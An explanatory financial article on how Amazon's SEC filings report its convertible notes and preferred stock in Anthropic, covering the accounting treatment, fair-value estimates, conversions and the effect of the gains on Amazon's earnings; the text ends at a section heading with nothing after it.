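# Amazon's SEC filings on its Anthropic investment: convertible notes, preferred stock and valuation gains

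## What Amazon bought and where it reported it

Amazon, the American retailer and cloud computing company, invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, through convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares of the borrower on agreed terms, so Amazon began as Anthropic's lender and became a shareholder as notes converted. Anthropic was a private company throughout this period and had no duty to publish accounts, so Amazon's reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, are the main public record of what became of the investment. Amazon reported $9.5 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic investments when it announced its results for the third quarter of 2025.

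### The reports and the terms in them

US listed companies file a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a 10-K after the fourth. The accounts in a 10-Q are unaudited, and SEC rules allow the company to omit some of the footnotes that annual accounts normally have. The 10-K covers the whole year and contains audited accounts, a description of the business and its risks, and management's discussion of the results. In Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the accounts begin on page 33 and the paragraph on Anthropic is on page 49, in the first footnote. Because Amazon files no 10-Q for October to December, a purchase in those months first appears in a periodic report early the following year. Two of Amazon's five payments to Anthropic were made in October to December quarters.

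When notes converted, Amazon received nonvoting preferred stock. Holders of this stock have no ordinary vote, but they have a claim ahead of common stockholders if, for instance, the company is sold or winds up. Accounting rules treat the notes and the stock differently.

It also depends on where in its accounts Amazon records a gain. The first quarter of 2024, when Amazon bought its second Anthropic note, is a convenient example because no note had yet converted. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 includes the first-quarter 2024 figures for comparison.

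- Operating income, which is sales minus the cost of running the business, was $15.3 billion.
- Below it comes "Other income (expense), net", where Amazon records gains and losses on its investments. That quarter it was a loss of $2.7 billion, mostly because shares in the electric-vehicle maker Rivian fell.
- Net income, the figure people usually mean by profit, was $10.4 billion after interest, tax and a small item for affiliated companies.
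- Other comprehensive income was a loss of $558 million. It holds changes in value that accounting rules keep out of net income, such as the effect of exchange rates on foreign subsidiaries. These amounts collect on the balance sheet in accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI), a part of shareholders' equity.

So a gain on Anthropic either raises net income and earnings per share, or goes to accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI) and affects neither. It doesn't change operating income in either case.

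Buying a note affects none of these measures, since Amazon swaps cash for another asset. The note goes into "Other assets" on the balance sheet. In the cash flow statement, the payment belongs in the line for acquisitions and "non-marketable investments", on which Amazon spent $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024. The line does not name Anthropic, but the $2.75 billion note would make up about four-fifths of that amount. In the first quarter of 2025, when Amazon bought no note, the line showed a net inflow of $48 million.

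### The five payments

Amazon announced the investment in September 2023. According to Digi.no's Norwegian news report *Amazon investerer i kunstig intelligens*, Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and Anthropic would move most of its software to the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and train its models on Amazon's chips. Amazon initially invested only $1.25 billion, through a note in the third quarter of 2023. Wilson (2023) reported that October in *Amazon talks AI, not grocery, during Q3 call* that the investment "could grow" to $4 billion.

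Amazon had the right to invest the rest of the $4 billion, also through a convertible note, before the end of March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported on 27 March that Amazon was using that right to invest the remaining $2.75 billion.

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Amazon agreed to invest a second $4 billion and immediately bought a $1.3 billion note. In its 10-Q for the following quarter, Amazon wrote that it "will invest an additional $2.7 billion by Q4 2025", which reads as a commitment and no longer as an option. It invested this remainder in two parts. A summary of Amazon's figures as of 30 September 2025 by Game Industry Library (2025) lists $1.3 billion already invested in the second quarter and $1.4 billion planned for the fourth. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 confirm both amounts and describe each purchase as "a new convertible note", which makes five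 notes in all.

The two plans therefore add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

1.25 + 2.75 = 4.0

1.3 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 4.0

Amazon (2026) later reported the same total of $8.0 billion in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026. Amazon spent all of it on convertible notes, and paid cash for Anthropic's preferred stock only after that quarter had ended.

### How the disclosure grew

At the end of 2023, a $1.25 billion note was a minor item for a company of Amazon's size. The first footnote to Amazon's 2023 annual accounts, *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, lists the main contents of "Other assets", with video and music first and warrants and "certain equity investments" further down. The list does not include convertible notes. Two years later, Amazon listed "convertible notes and certain equity investments" first.

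By the first quarter of 2025, most of the passage on non-marketable investments in Note 2 of Amazon's 10-Q was about Anthropic. Amazon listed the quarter and amount of each of the first three notes, along with the $2.7 billion still to come. It classified the notes as available-for-sale, which means that it carried them at fair value but kept unrealized gains out of profit. Fair value is the estimated price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Amazon put the notes in Level 3, the category for fair values based on inputs that can't be observed in the market, and therefore on the company's own assumptions. The rest of the passage covered the valuation method, the first conversion into preferred stock and the cloud arrangement with AWS.

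The 2025 10-K has about 400 words on the same subjects, followed by about 100 on events after year-end. The passage also moved and appears in Note 1, which covers Amazon's accounting policies, after a general paragraph on how the company accounts for convertible notes.

Amazon's filings gave less detail about the purchases over time, even as the text on the investment grew longer. In the 10-K, Amazon combined the first three notes into a single total of $5.3 billion "from Q3 2023 to Q4 2024". In the next 10-Q, it combined all five into $8.0 billion. The latest filing does not show that the first payment was $1.25 billion or that Amazon invested under two separate agreements. In place of these details, Amazon mostly described conversions and changes in value. By then the filing also had a separate labelled passage on Anthropic, next to one on OpenAI, a company Amazon had invested in that quarter.

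Amazon also made a smaller change to the table that breaks down "Other income (expense), net". In the 2024 annual accounts the table had five lines, none of them for available-for-sale debt. The 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025, when the first conversion took place, has a sixth line for gains and losses moved out of AOCI. Amazon then filled in the new line for earlier years, with losses of $65 million for 2023 and $7 million for 2024. These had been included in "Other, net", since the category was too small to need its own line before the notes converted. They equal Amazon's net losses on sales of ordinary marketable debt in the same years, so they were unrelated to Anthropic.

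The table below shows the reports alongside the payments. The $5.3 billion and the final $8.0 billion are Amazon's own totals. The other cumulative figures from 2024 onward are sums of its rounded amounts.

| Report | Period ends | Cash invested to date | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-Q, Q3 2023 | 30 Sept 2023 | $1.25 billion | First note |
| 10-K, 2023 | 31 Dec 2023 | $1.25 billion | No purchase in the quarter; convertible notes not yet on the list of main "Other assets" |
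| 10-Q, Q1 2024 | 31 March 2024 | $4.0 billion | Second note, $2.75 billion, completing the first plan |
| 10-K, 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | $5.3 billion | Second agreement; third note, $1.3 billion |
| 10-Q, Q1 2025 | 31 March 2025 | $5.3 billion | First conversion; $2.7 billion still to pay; extra line in the other-income table |
| 10-Q, Q2 2025 | 30 June 2025 | $6.6 billion | Fourth note, $1.3 billion |
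| 10-Q, Q3 2025 | 30 Sept 2025 | $6.6 billion | Further conversion; $1.4 billion planned for Q4 |
| 10-K, 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | $8.0 billion | Fifth note, $1.4 billion; convertible notes at the head of "Other assets" |
| 10-Q, Q1 2026 | 31 March 2026 | $8.0 billion | One total for all the notes; Anthropic named among the companies Amazon does not consolidate |

### The AWS arrangement

Anthropic is also Amazon's customer. In the 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025, the 2025 10-K and the 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon used the same sentence to disclose a commercial arrangement with Anthropic "primarily for the provision of AWS cloud services", including the use of AWS chips. Amazon did not give a price, volume or duration in that sentence. Any long-term spending commitment from Anthropic would be included in Amazon's company-wide total of unfulfilled customer contracts, mostly for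 AWS, which Amazon put at about $244 billion at the end of 2025.

In its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon disclosed that OpenAI was adding $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion AWS commitment, but it gave no dollar figure for the cloud arrangement in the passage on Anthropic.

The only news in that passage was that the two companies had amended their arrangement after the quarter ended. It now includes contractual obligations on the performance of AWS chips, and Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion of further financing available. None of this was available at the start, but portions become available as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering computing capacity. Anthropic can then draw on them by issuing Amazon new convertible notes or, after a stock market listing, common stock. Amazon had been both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it since 2023,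 and the new terms make this further financing depend on the capacity it supplies.

### Why Anthropic's accounts stay out of Amazon's

Amazon does not consolidate Anthropic, meaning it does not add Anthropic's sales, costs, assets and debts to its own, line by line. In its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025 and its 2025 10-K, Amazon wrote only that "certain of our investments" were in entities it did not consolidate "because we are not the primary beneficiary". A year after that 10-Q, it added the names of Anthropic and OpenAI to the sentence and said that the most it could generally lose was the recorded value of the investments plus any funding it still had to provide.

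"Primary beneficiary" is a term from US accounting rules. A company normally consolidates a business if it holds most of the votes. Where votes are a poor guide to who is in control, the rules apply a second test to everyone with a variable interest, meaning a stake whose value rises and falls with the fortunes of the business. The primary beneficiary is the holder that has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the business's economic performance and an exposure to losses or gains that could be significant to the business. It must consolidate the business even if it has few votes or none. Amazon consolidates some entities on this ground, including certain ones in India and others that support its healthcare services and video production.

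Amazon has not explained whether it lacks power or exposure in Anthropic's case. It has invested $8.0 billion, so it plainly has exposure and presumably lacks power. Nonvoting preferred stock and a loan are both consistent with a lack of power, but they don't prove it, because contracts can also confer power.

Amazon does not account for its Anthropic preferred stock under the equity method, a middle treatment in which an investor with significant influence books its share of the other company's profit or loss. Amazon concluded that it could exercise significant influence over Rivian, in which it held about 14% at the end of 2024, citing its shares, a contract to buy vehicles and an Amazon employee on Rivian's board. This contrast does not necessarily mean that Amazon has less influence over Anthropic, because the equity method applies only to common stock and to holdings that behave much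 like it, which preferred stock often does not.

If Amazon consolidated Anthropic, it would report Anthropic's operating losses or profits as its own. It would remove the notes from its balance sheet, because they would be debt within the group. It would also stop counting AWS's sales to Anthropic as revenue, because Amazon eliminates transactions between companies it consolidates.

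## How the notes were valued while Amazon held them

Amazon revalued its Anthropic notes every quarter but did not include the increases in its profit while it held them. By the end of 2024, the notes were worth about $8.5 billion more than Amazon had paid for them. Amazon still reported a loss of $2.25 billion in "Other income (expense), net" for that year, mostly because of its investment in Rivian.

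### Why a convertible note counts as debt

The US accounting standard on debt securities, ASC 320 (Accounting Standards Codification 320), defines a debt security as one that represents a creditor relationship, meaning that the issuer owes the holder money. A convertible note fits that definition until it converts, even if the right to convert accounts for nearly all of its value, because until then Amazon is owed a loan and has no shares from it.

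Amazon classified the notes as available-for-sale, the class ASC 320 uses for debt securities that fit neither of its other two classes. The first is for securities a company intends to hold until repayment, which it can carry at cost. That intention is hard to reconcile with buying a note for its conversion right. The second is the trading class, for securities bought for quick resale, and changes in their value are recorded in profit.

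Amazon's own choice was part of the reason the notes' gains did not reach net income as they arose. US accounting rules let a company elect, when it buys a debt security, to record all changes in its fair value in net income. A separate rule can require a company to split a conversion right from the loan and record the right's gains in net income, but it generally applies only where the holder could settle in cash or in shares that are easy to sell. Anthropic's shares had no public market, which is presumably why Amazon valued each note as a whole.

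### From the payment to AOCI

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose Amazon buys a note for $1.0 billion and the note's fair value rises to $1.4 billion by the end of the quarter.

1. On purchase, Amazon records a $1.0 billion asset in place of the cash.
2. At the end of the quarter, it estimates the fair value again and raises the asset by $0.4 billion.
3. It owes no tax on the gain yet, but would if it sold the note at that price. It therefore records a deferred tax liability, which at a 25% rate is $0.1 billion.
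4. The other $0.3 billion goes through other comprehensive income into AOCI. Net income and earnings per share do not change.
5. If the fair value falls to $1.2 billion in the next quarter, Amazon reverses half of these entries, and again profit does not change.

The 25% tax rate is close to Amazon's own. In the first quarter of 2025, Amazon moved $3,263 million of gains on available-for-sale debt out of AOCI. The related tax was $809 million, or 24.8%. A year later the rate was 25.5%.

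The one exception in step 5 is a credit loss, a shortfall in what the lender expects to collect. Amazon records credit losses in "Other income (expense), net", so they reduce net income. The exception applies only when fair value is below cost, which at the end of 2025 would have required the notes to lose about 86% of their value. If their value had halved, AOCI would have dropped by roughly $17 billion after tax and net income would have stayed the same.

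Amazon's reports give the unrealized gain on the notes before tax but total AOCI after tax, so the figures can look inconsistent. At the end of 2025, Amazon reported a gain of $39.5 billion "included in" AOCI, while total AOCI on its balance sheet was only $28.2 billion. At a 25% tax rate, the gain comes to about $29.6 billion after tax, slightly more than total AOCI, so the other items in AOCI must have added up to a small loss.

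The AOCI total was even less informative a year earlier, when it stood at minus $34 million although the notes had contributed roughly $6.4 billion after tax. Accumulated losses, which must have come mainly from exchange rates, had offset that gain.

### What goes into a Level 3 estimate

Anthropic's notes have no quoted price. Accounting rules rank fair values by the evidence behind them. Level 1 values are quoted prices for the identical asset, and Level 2 values come from other market data, such as prices of similar securities. Amazon classifies the notes as Level 3, which relies most on its own assumptions. Amazon listed the same inputs for the notes in its 2025 10-K and its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026, but gave no figures for them.

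**The notes' own rights** probably matter most. If Amazon could convert only at the price new investors were paying, a note that cost $1 billion would always buy about $1 billion of stock, and its fair value would stay near cost. At the end of 2025, Amazon valued the notes it still held at about 7.3 times their cost. On average, then, they must convert at a fixed or limited price that is at most about a seventh of what Amazon thought the stock was worth. The ownership cap, which limits the share of Anthropic that Amazon may hold through conversion, lowers the estimate if it delays or prevents some conversions. As a lender, Amazon also has a claim to repayment ahead of stockholders, which would support the notes' value if Anthropic were failing but adds little at seven times cost. Outsiders can't work out the conversion price from Amazon's description.

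A company that has raised money many times has several classes of stock with different claims, and a note's value depends on what is left after the other holders take their share. The notes are worth less if there are more shares or more holders who are paid first. Anthropic did not publish accounts, so outsiders could only partly reconstruct its share structure.

When investors buy newly issued Anthropic shares, Amazon can use the price they paid to estimate the value of its notes. This input is the easiest to check because companies often announce such rounds. According to INDmoney, an investment platform, Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. An announced valuation usually applies the price of the newest shares to every share in the company, and Amazon still has to adjust that price because its notes carry different rights.

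Amazon also considers "anticipated securities offerings", which are rounds that have not happened yet. Outsiders can't know what Amazon expected on a given date, but its results for the first quarter of 2026 offer a clue. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $12.3 billion that quarter, or 83%, because of an observable change in price. The notes convert into the same kind of stock, yet after allowing for conversions they gained only about $1.3 billion before tax, or roughly 3%. The most likely explanation is that Amazon had already assumed most of the higher price when it valued the notes in December, but under accounting rules it couldn't raise the value of the stock until there was an actual transaction. This isn't certain, because a change in some other input could have offset part of the increase in the notes' value.

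Valuing the notes involved forecasting the time to a liquidity event and its type. Such an event, for example a stock market listing or a sale of the company, lets investors turn their holding into cash or tradable shares. A later event generally lowers the value today because investors wait longer for their money. The type matters because preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists and loses its right to be paid first, whereas in a sale that right can affect how the proceeds are divided. Outsiders can make their own forecasts, but they don't know Amazon's.

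Amazon applies a discount for lack of marketability because a buyer would pay less for a note that is hard to resell. Each percentage point of discount is worth about half a billion dollars, based on the notes' value at the end of 2025, so two competent valuers who differed by five points would reach values more than $2 billion apart. Amazon does not disclose the percentage it used.

### The balances from 2023 to March 2026

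The early gains were small. In the first quarter of 2024, Amazon recorded $694 million of new pre-tax gains on all its available-for-sale debt investments. It held one Anthropic note at the start of the quarter and two by the end. Most of the gains probably came from these notes, because Amazon's ordinary bonds are worth close to what it paid for them. By the end of the year, Amazon held three notes that had cost $5.3 billion, and it valued them at about $13.8 billion.

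For March 2025 Amazon gave only a combined figure, again $13.8 billion, for the notes and the preferred stock it had received for some of them. In the same 10-Q, Amazon reported that its holdings of private-company stock outside the equity method grew from $989 million to $6.1 billion during the quarter. If nearly all of that increase was Anthropic stock, the stock made up about $5.1 billion of the combined figure and the remaining notes about $8.7 billion.

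At the end of 2025 Amazon reported the notes separately, at $45.8 billion, along with the gain of $39.5 billion. The difference is the cost of the notes it still held:

45.8 − 39.5 = 6.3

Amazon had paid $8.0 billion for all five notes, so the notes that converted accounted for about $1.7 billion of that. The $6.3 billion for the remaining notes is their amortized cost, which can include accrued interest as well as the cash paid.

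In the table below, amounts are in billions of dollars, and those marked "about" are worked out from Amazon's rounded figures.

| Date | Fair value of notes held | Pre-tax unrealized gain | Cost of notes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2024 | 13.8 | about 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 31 March 2025 | about 8.7 | about 5.2 | about 3.5 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | 45.8 | 39.5 | about 6.3 |
| 31 March 2026 | 42.2 | 36.3 | about 5.9 |

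The total reported value of the notes fell in two of these quarters only because some of them converted. The large increase, about $37 billion, came between March and December 2025. Amazon bought $2.7 billion of new notes in those months, which accounts for little of the increase.

### The entry in comprehensive income

Amazon reports changes in AOCI in its statement of comprehensive income, where available-for-sale debt has two main lines. One is for new unrealized gains and losses, and the other removes amounts that Amazon has moved into profit. Amazon's ordinary bonds are in the same lines, but their effect is usually small next to Anthropic's. In millions of dollars after tax, the first quarters of three years looked like this:

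| | Q1 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in net unrealized gains | 536 | 37 | 826 |
| Moved into profit | 1 | −2,454 | −3,337 |
| Net change | 537 | −2,417 | −2,511 |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are negative because gains moved from AOCI to profit when notes converted, not because the debt lost value. Amazon had small new gains in both quarters.

For 2025 as a whole, the new gain on the notes follows from the opening and closing balances. Amazon began the year with about $8.5 billion of unrealized gain, moved $5.6 billion of it into profit and ended with $39.5 billion. In billions of dollars before tax:

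39.5 − 8.5 + 5.6 = 36.6

So the notes gained about $36.6 billion during the year, or roughly $27 billion after tax. Total accumulated other comprehensive income rose by $28.3 billion, from minus $34 million to $28.2 billion. New after-tax gains on the notes were about as large as that entire increase. Conversions reduced the total, and other items, probably mostly exchange rates, made up the difference. Amazon's net income for the year was $77.7 billion, and earnings per share excluded these after-tax gains, which equaled more than a third of that amount.

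### The notes after March 2026

According to INDmoney, Amazon valued the notes at $97.9 billion in its filing for June 2026, $55.7 billion more than in March. INDmoney also reports that Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic during the quarter. Amazon says $5.0 billion of its investment after March went into preferred stock, so at most $5 billion went into new notes. At least $50 billion of the increase therefore came from a higher estimate of what the notes were worth.

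That amount went to AOCI, but Amazon's profit also rose sharply in the same quarter because of its preferred stock and note conversions. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter pre-tax other income of $53.4 billion, primarily from Anthropic, so the gain in profit was roughly similar in size to the one in AOCI.

Profit did not jump like this in the third quarter. In its results for that quarter, Amazon (2026) mentioned no new Anthropic gain and attributed a small fall in net income from a year earlier primarily to the $9.5 billion gain it had recorded in the earlier period. Operating income was $28.1 billion, close to the second quarter's $27.5 billion, but net income dropped from $62.6 billion to $20.7 billion. That is about what would remain of operating income after ordinary taxes, which also suggests that there was no large investment gain.

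Profit therefore doesn't show how the notes' value changed that quarter. Even if the notes Amazon still held had risen as much as in the second quarter, Amazon would have recorded the whole gain in AOCI and deferred tax under the available-for-sale rules.

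## How conversions and funding rounds moved gains into profit

The gain on an Anthropic note stayed in AOCI until the note converted into nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon then recorded it as a reclassification gain in "Other income (expense), net", which is part of profit. After conversion, the stock could add to profit again through an upward adjustment, which Amazon records when comparable shares sell at a higher price. Reclassification gains and upward adjustments together added about $12.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax income in 2025, and more than five times as much in the first half of 2026.

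### What happens when a note converts

Once a note converts, Amazon no longer holds a debt security and must include the gain in profit. The hypothetical note from the previous section, for example, cost $1.0 billion and rose to $1.4 billion, and the tax rate is again 25%.

1. Amazon removes the note from its balance sheet at $1.4 billion and records preferred stock at the same value.
2. It takes the after-tax gain of $0.3 billion out of AOCI.
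3. It reports a $0.4 billion gain in other income and $0.1 billion of tax expense, which raises net income by $0.3 billion.

Shareholders' equity does not change, because AOCI falls by as much as accumulated profits rise. In its 2025 10-K, Amazon describes the stock as "accounted for at cost", but the starting cost is the fair value on the day of conversion. In the example, that is $1.4 billion, although Amazon paid $1.0 billion.

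A gain reclassified into profit may therefore have built up in earlier periods. In the first quarter of 2025, Amazon reclassified about $3.3 billion of gains into profit, while new pre-tax gains on all its available-for-sale debt came to $48 million, so nearly all of the $3.3 billion must have built up by the end of 2024.

### When the preferred stock can change value

ASC 321, the US accounting standard on equity investments, normally requires a company to carry stock at fair value and record every change in profit. For stock without a readily available price, the company may choose what the standard calls the measurement alternative. It then leaves the stock at cost until one of two things happens:

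- **An observable price change.** Someone buys or sells the same or a similar investment in the same company, in an orderly transaction. The recorded value goes up or down to reflect that price.
- **An impairment.** The company concludes that the stock has lost value and writes it down to fair value. Amazon checks for this every quarter by looking at the investee's recent results, sales of its shares and other public information.

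Bad news can thus lower the recorded value without a transaction, but good news can't raise it without one.

Applying an observed price still takes judgment. New investors often buy a newer class of stock with different rights, so Amazon has to decide whether that class is similar enough to its own and adjust for any differences. Amazon's 2025 10-K classifies these adjustments as Level 3, even though a share sale prompts them.

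Amazon's Anthropic gains are only loosely "mark-to-market," though they are commonly called that. Marking to market means revaluing a holding at its current market price on every reporting date. Amazon does that with its publicly traded Rivian shares, which were the main reason for its $1.3 billion loss on marketable stock in 2024 and its $1.4 billion gain in 2025. Its Anthropic stock can stay at an old price for months. In its 2025 10-K, Amazon reported $14.8 billion of this stock at year-end and forecast an upward adjustment of about $12 billion in the following quarter. The term fits reclassification gains even less well, because those come from a change in the form of the investment and may reflect increases from earlier quarters.

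### The four quarters with large gains

Each large gain came in a quarter when Anthropic raised money. The table gives the amounts Anthropic announced, with valuations that include the new money. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Anthropic's funding round | Reclassification gain | Upward adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3.5 at a valuation of 61.5 (March) | 3.3 | none | 3.3 |
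| Q3 2025 | 13 at 183 (September) | 2.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 30 at 380 (February) | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 65 at 965 (May) | none | about 50.5 | about 50.5 |

Amazon made no upward adjustment in the first quarter of 2025 because it had just received its first Anthropic stock and recorded it at fair value.

By September 2025, Amazon had already recorded roughly $5.1 billion of stock from the first conversion. If the whole $7.2 billion adjustment applied to that stock, its value rose to about 2.4 times the previous amount. Anthropic's valuation before the new money was $170 billion, about 2.8 times the March figure. The two multiples are compatible, because the share price would have risen less than the valuation if Anthropic had issued more shares in between.

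In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, Amazon bought preferred stock for cash and no notes converted. Its first-quarter 10-Q had disclosed a $5.0 billion purchase made after the end of March and an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more in Anthropic's future share sales. Any use of that option would reduce the $20 billion of further financing described earlier. According to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), a news item citing the second-quarter 10-Q, Amazon spent $10 billion on the stock during the quarter, so it probably used the option in full.

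Buying stock at the going price produces no gain. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) moved nothing from AOCI into profit. Upward adjustments to the Anthropic stock account for about $50.5 billion of the quarter's $53.4 billion of other income. The price of the May round gives nearly the same number. Before the new money, Anthropic's valuation was $900 billion, compared with $380 billion in February. Suppose Amazon made its first $5.0 billion purchase at February's price and the second in the May round itself. It then had $37.0 billion of stock to revalue, and if the share price rose in line with the valuation, the gain in billions of dollars was:

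37.0 × (900 ÷ 380 − 1) ≈ 50.6

If the whole $10 billion went into stock, as the Newsquawk figure indicates, Amazon bought no new notes that quarter, and all of the $55.7 billion increase in the notes' value was unrealized gain. Amazon's statement of comprehensive income is consistent with this. It shows $42.0 billion of new gains on available-for-sale debt after $13.7 billion of tax, or $55.7 billion before tax.

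### The first quarter of 2026, step by step

The first quarter of 2026 is the best one to work through, because Amazon reported the opening and closing balances of both the notes and the stock. Its preferred stock rose from $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion. In billions of dollars, the upward adjustment explains most of the increase:

14.8 + 12.3 = 27.1

The remaining $4.9 billion is the value of the notes that converted:

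32.0 − 27.1 = 4.9

Amazon reclassified a gain of $4.5 billion on those notes, so they had cost about $0.4 billion. The cost of the notes Amazon still held also fell by about $0.4 billion during the quarter, which supports the figure.

The converted notes were worth around twelve times what Amazon had paid for them, compared with about seven times for all the notes it held in December. The first multiple is imprecise because rounding matters a lot when the cost is so small, but it suggests that these notes converted at an unusually low price per share.

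Both parts of the $16.8 billion raised profit, but only the $12.3 billion was a new increase in the recorded value of Amazon's assets. The other $4.5 billion was already on the balance sheet as part of the notes' fair value and moved, after tax, from AOCI to accumulated profits.

In its 10-K, Amazon forecast about $12 billion for the stock, which was close, and about $3 billion for the conversion gain, which was $1.5 billion too low. Amazon did not explain the difference, but a further conversion after the 10-K came out in early February would account for it.

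### How much of the gain had reached profit

At the end of 2025, Amazon's Anthropic stock and notes had a combined recorded value of $60.6 billion:

14.8 + 45.8 = 60.6

Of the gain included in that value, $12.8 billion had passed through profit:

3.3 + 2.3 + 7.2 = 12.8

Another $39.5 billion was still in AOCI, before tax, so about a quarter of the gain had reached profit. Subtracting both parts of the gain from $60.6 billion leaves $8.3 billion, slightly more than the $8.0 billion Amazon paid. Rounding and accrued interest on the notes could explain the difference.

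The $60.6 billion sum of balance sheet amounts understates what the investment was worth because it combines prices from different dates. Amazon carried the notes at their estimated value for December, but still carried the stock at the price from the September round. With the next quarter's upward adjustment, the total would have been about $72.9 billion.

By the end of March 2026, Amazon had recorded about $29.6 billion of gains in profit and $36.3 billion in AOCI. By the end of June, the figures were roughly $80 billion and $92 billion, so nearly half of the total gain was in profit. The preferred stock would then have been worth about $92.5 billion, consisting of the March balance, $10 billion of purchases and the upward adjustment. That is close to the $97.9 billion INDmoney reported for the notes.

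### What the gains did to reported earnings

The $9.5 billion gain in the third quarter of 2025 made up 34% of that quarter's pre-tax income and was equal to 55% of operating income, which did not include the gain. Amazon (2025) reported pre-tax income of $28.2 billion, operating income of $17.4 billion and net income of $21.2 billion for the quarter.

At a 25% tax rate, the gain added about $7.1 billion to net income, or 66 cents of the $1.95 in earnings per share. Without it, net income would have fallen about 8% from a year earlier instead of rising 38%. But Amazon also recorded $4.3 billion of unusual charges that quarter, for a legal settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and for severance. Without the gain or the charges, pre-tax income would have been about $23.0 billion, up 27% from $18.0 billion a year earlier. That increase is a better measure of how fast Amazon's ordinary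 business was growing than the rise in net income.

Amazon received no cash from the gain. Anthropic paid Amazon nothing when the notes converted, and the money from the September round went to Anthropic. Amazon's cash flow statement subtracts non-cash income from net income, including $10.1 billion of non-operating income that quarter.

Critics complain that such gains make earnings look better than they are. The effect is strongest on net income and measures calculated from it, such as the price-to-earnings ratio. Amazon's earnings per share for the twelve months to June 2026 were $12.44, up from $6.55 a year earlier, so at an unchanged share price the ratio would have fallen by almost half, making the stock look cheaper. In a research note for S&P Global, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) wrote that the unusually large second-quarter earnings surprise "should be viewed in context" because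 of the Anthropic income.

Amazon's reported second-quarter earnings of $5.75 per share included the Anthropic gain, but the consensus estimate of $1.82 did not, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026). Removing all other income, taxed at about 25%, leaves roughly $2.05 per share, which beat the estimate by about 23 cents rather than $3.93.

In its defence, Amazon names the gains near the top of its results and keeps them out of operating income. It did this with the $9.5 billion in 2025 and, in Amazon (2026), with the $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its published forecasts cover sales and operating income, neither of which includes the gains. Amazon also has little choice about recording the gains in profit, because accounting rules require it to do so when a note converts or when a funding round sets a higher price for stock held under the measurement alternative.

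Amazon discloses the gains, but that does not make its net income comparable from one period to the next. In its annual results, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $77.7 billion for 2025, up from $59.2 billion in 2024. The Anthropic gains, about $9.6 billion after tax, supplied roughly half of that increase. The distortion can also make growth look weaker, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon's net income fell slightly although its operating income rose by 61%.

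In its release for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon said that net income "includes pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion", which makes it easy to overstate the gains' share of profit. Press comparisons that divide $9.5 billion by the $21.2 billion of net income get 45%, which is too high because the gains are before tax and net income is after tax. The correct comparison is between pre-tax gains and pre-tax income, or between after-tax gains and net income. The table shows how much difference this makes.

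| Quarter | Gain, pre-tax | Share of pre-tax income | Mistaken share, using net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $3.3 billion | 15% | 19% |
| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | 34% | 45% |
| Q1 2026 | $16.8 billion | 42% | 56% |
| Q2 2026 | about $50.5 billion | about 62% | about 81% |

Operating income excludes the gains on Amazon's Anthropic investment, but it includes what AWS earns by selling computing services to Anthropic. Anthropic may have paid for some of those services with money Amazon invested. According to Newsquawk, a central question in such deals is how much money returns to the investor as cloud spending. Subtracting the investment gains from Amazon's profit does not show that amount.

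## What the filings left out and what Anthropic's prospectus showed

Amazon's filings for 2023 to 2025 did not disclose how much of Anthropic it owned, the price at which its notes converted into stock, how many shares it had received or could still receive, or why only part of the notes converted each time. In its 2025 10-K, Amazon mentioned the "portions" that had converted that year but gave no reason. Amazon reported another partial conversion in its next 10-Q, and the passage in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) contains no explanation either.

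Anthropic answered most of these questions when it went public. It filed its first public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after selling shares at $83. All share counts and prices below are adjusted for a ten-for-one split in September 2026.

### Guessing the stake from Amazon's balance sheet

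Without a share count, outsiders divided the value on Amazon's balance sheet by Anthropic's latest valuation. INDmoney did this with the June 2026 figures, in billions of dollars:

(92.5 + 97.9) ÷ 965 = 19.7%

INDmoney called the result an implied economic estimate and warned that it was not a count of shares. The same method gives a higher estimate, 24.7%, three months later, because Amazon carried its Anthropic investment at $238.7 billion at the end of September and Anthropic had announced no newer valuation. Amazon's preferred stock was still on the books at $92.5 billion, so the increase came entirely from Amazon's estimate of what the notes were worth.

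Mixing dates can cause a bigger error. In June, Fortune (2026) used Amazon's March balances to put the stake at roughly $74 billion, and the same article mentioned Anthropic's new $965 billion valuation. A reader who divided the stake by the valuation would conclude that Amazon owned less than 8% of Anthropic.

The valuation is also a poor divisor because it is a share price multiplied by a share count that usually includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic sold stock at $58.90 a share in the May round, so a $965 billion valuation implies about 16.4 billion shares. Only 13.2 billion were outstanding after the November offering, which added more than 800 million new shares.

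### The conversion terms

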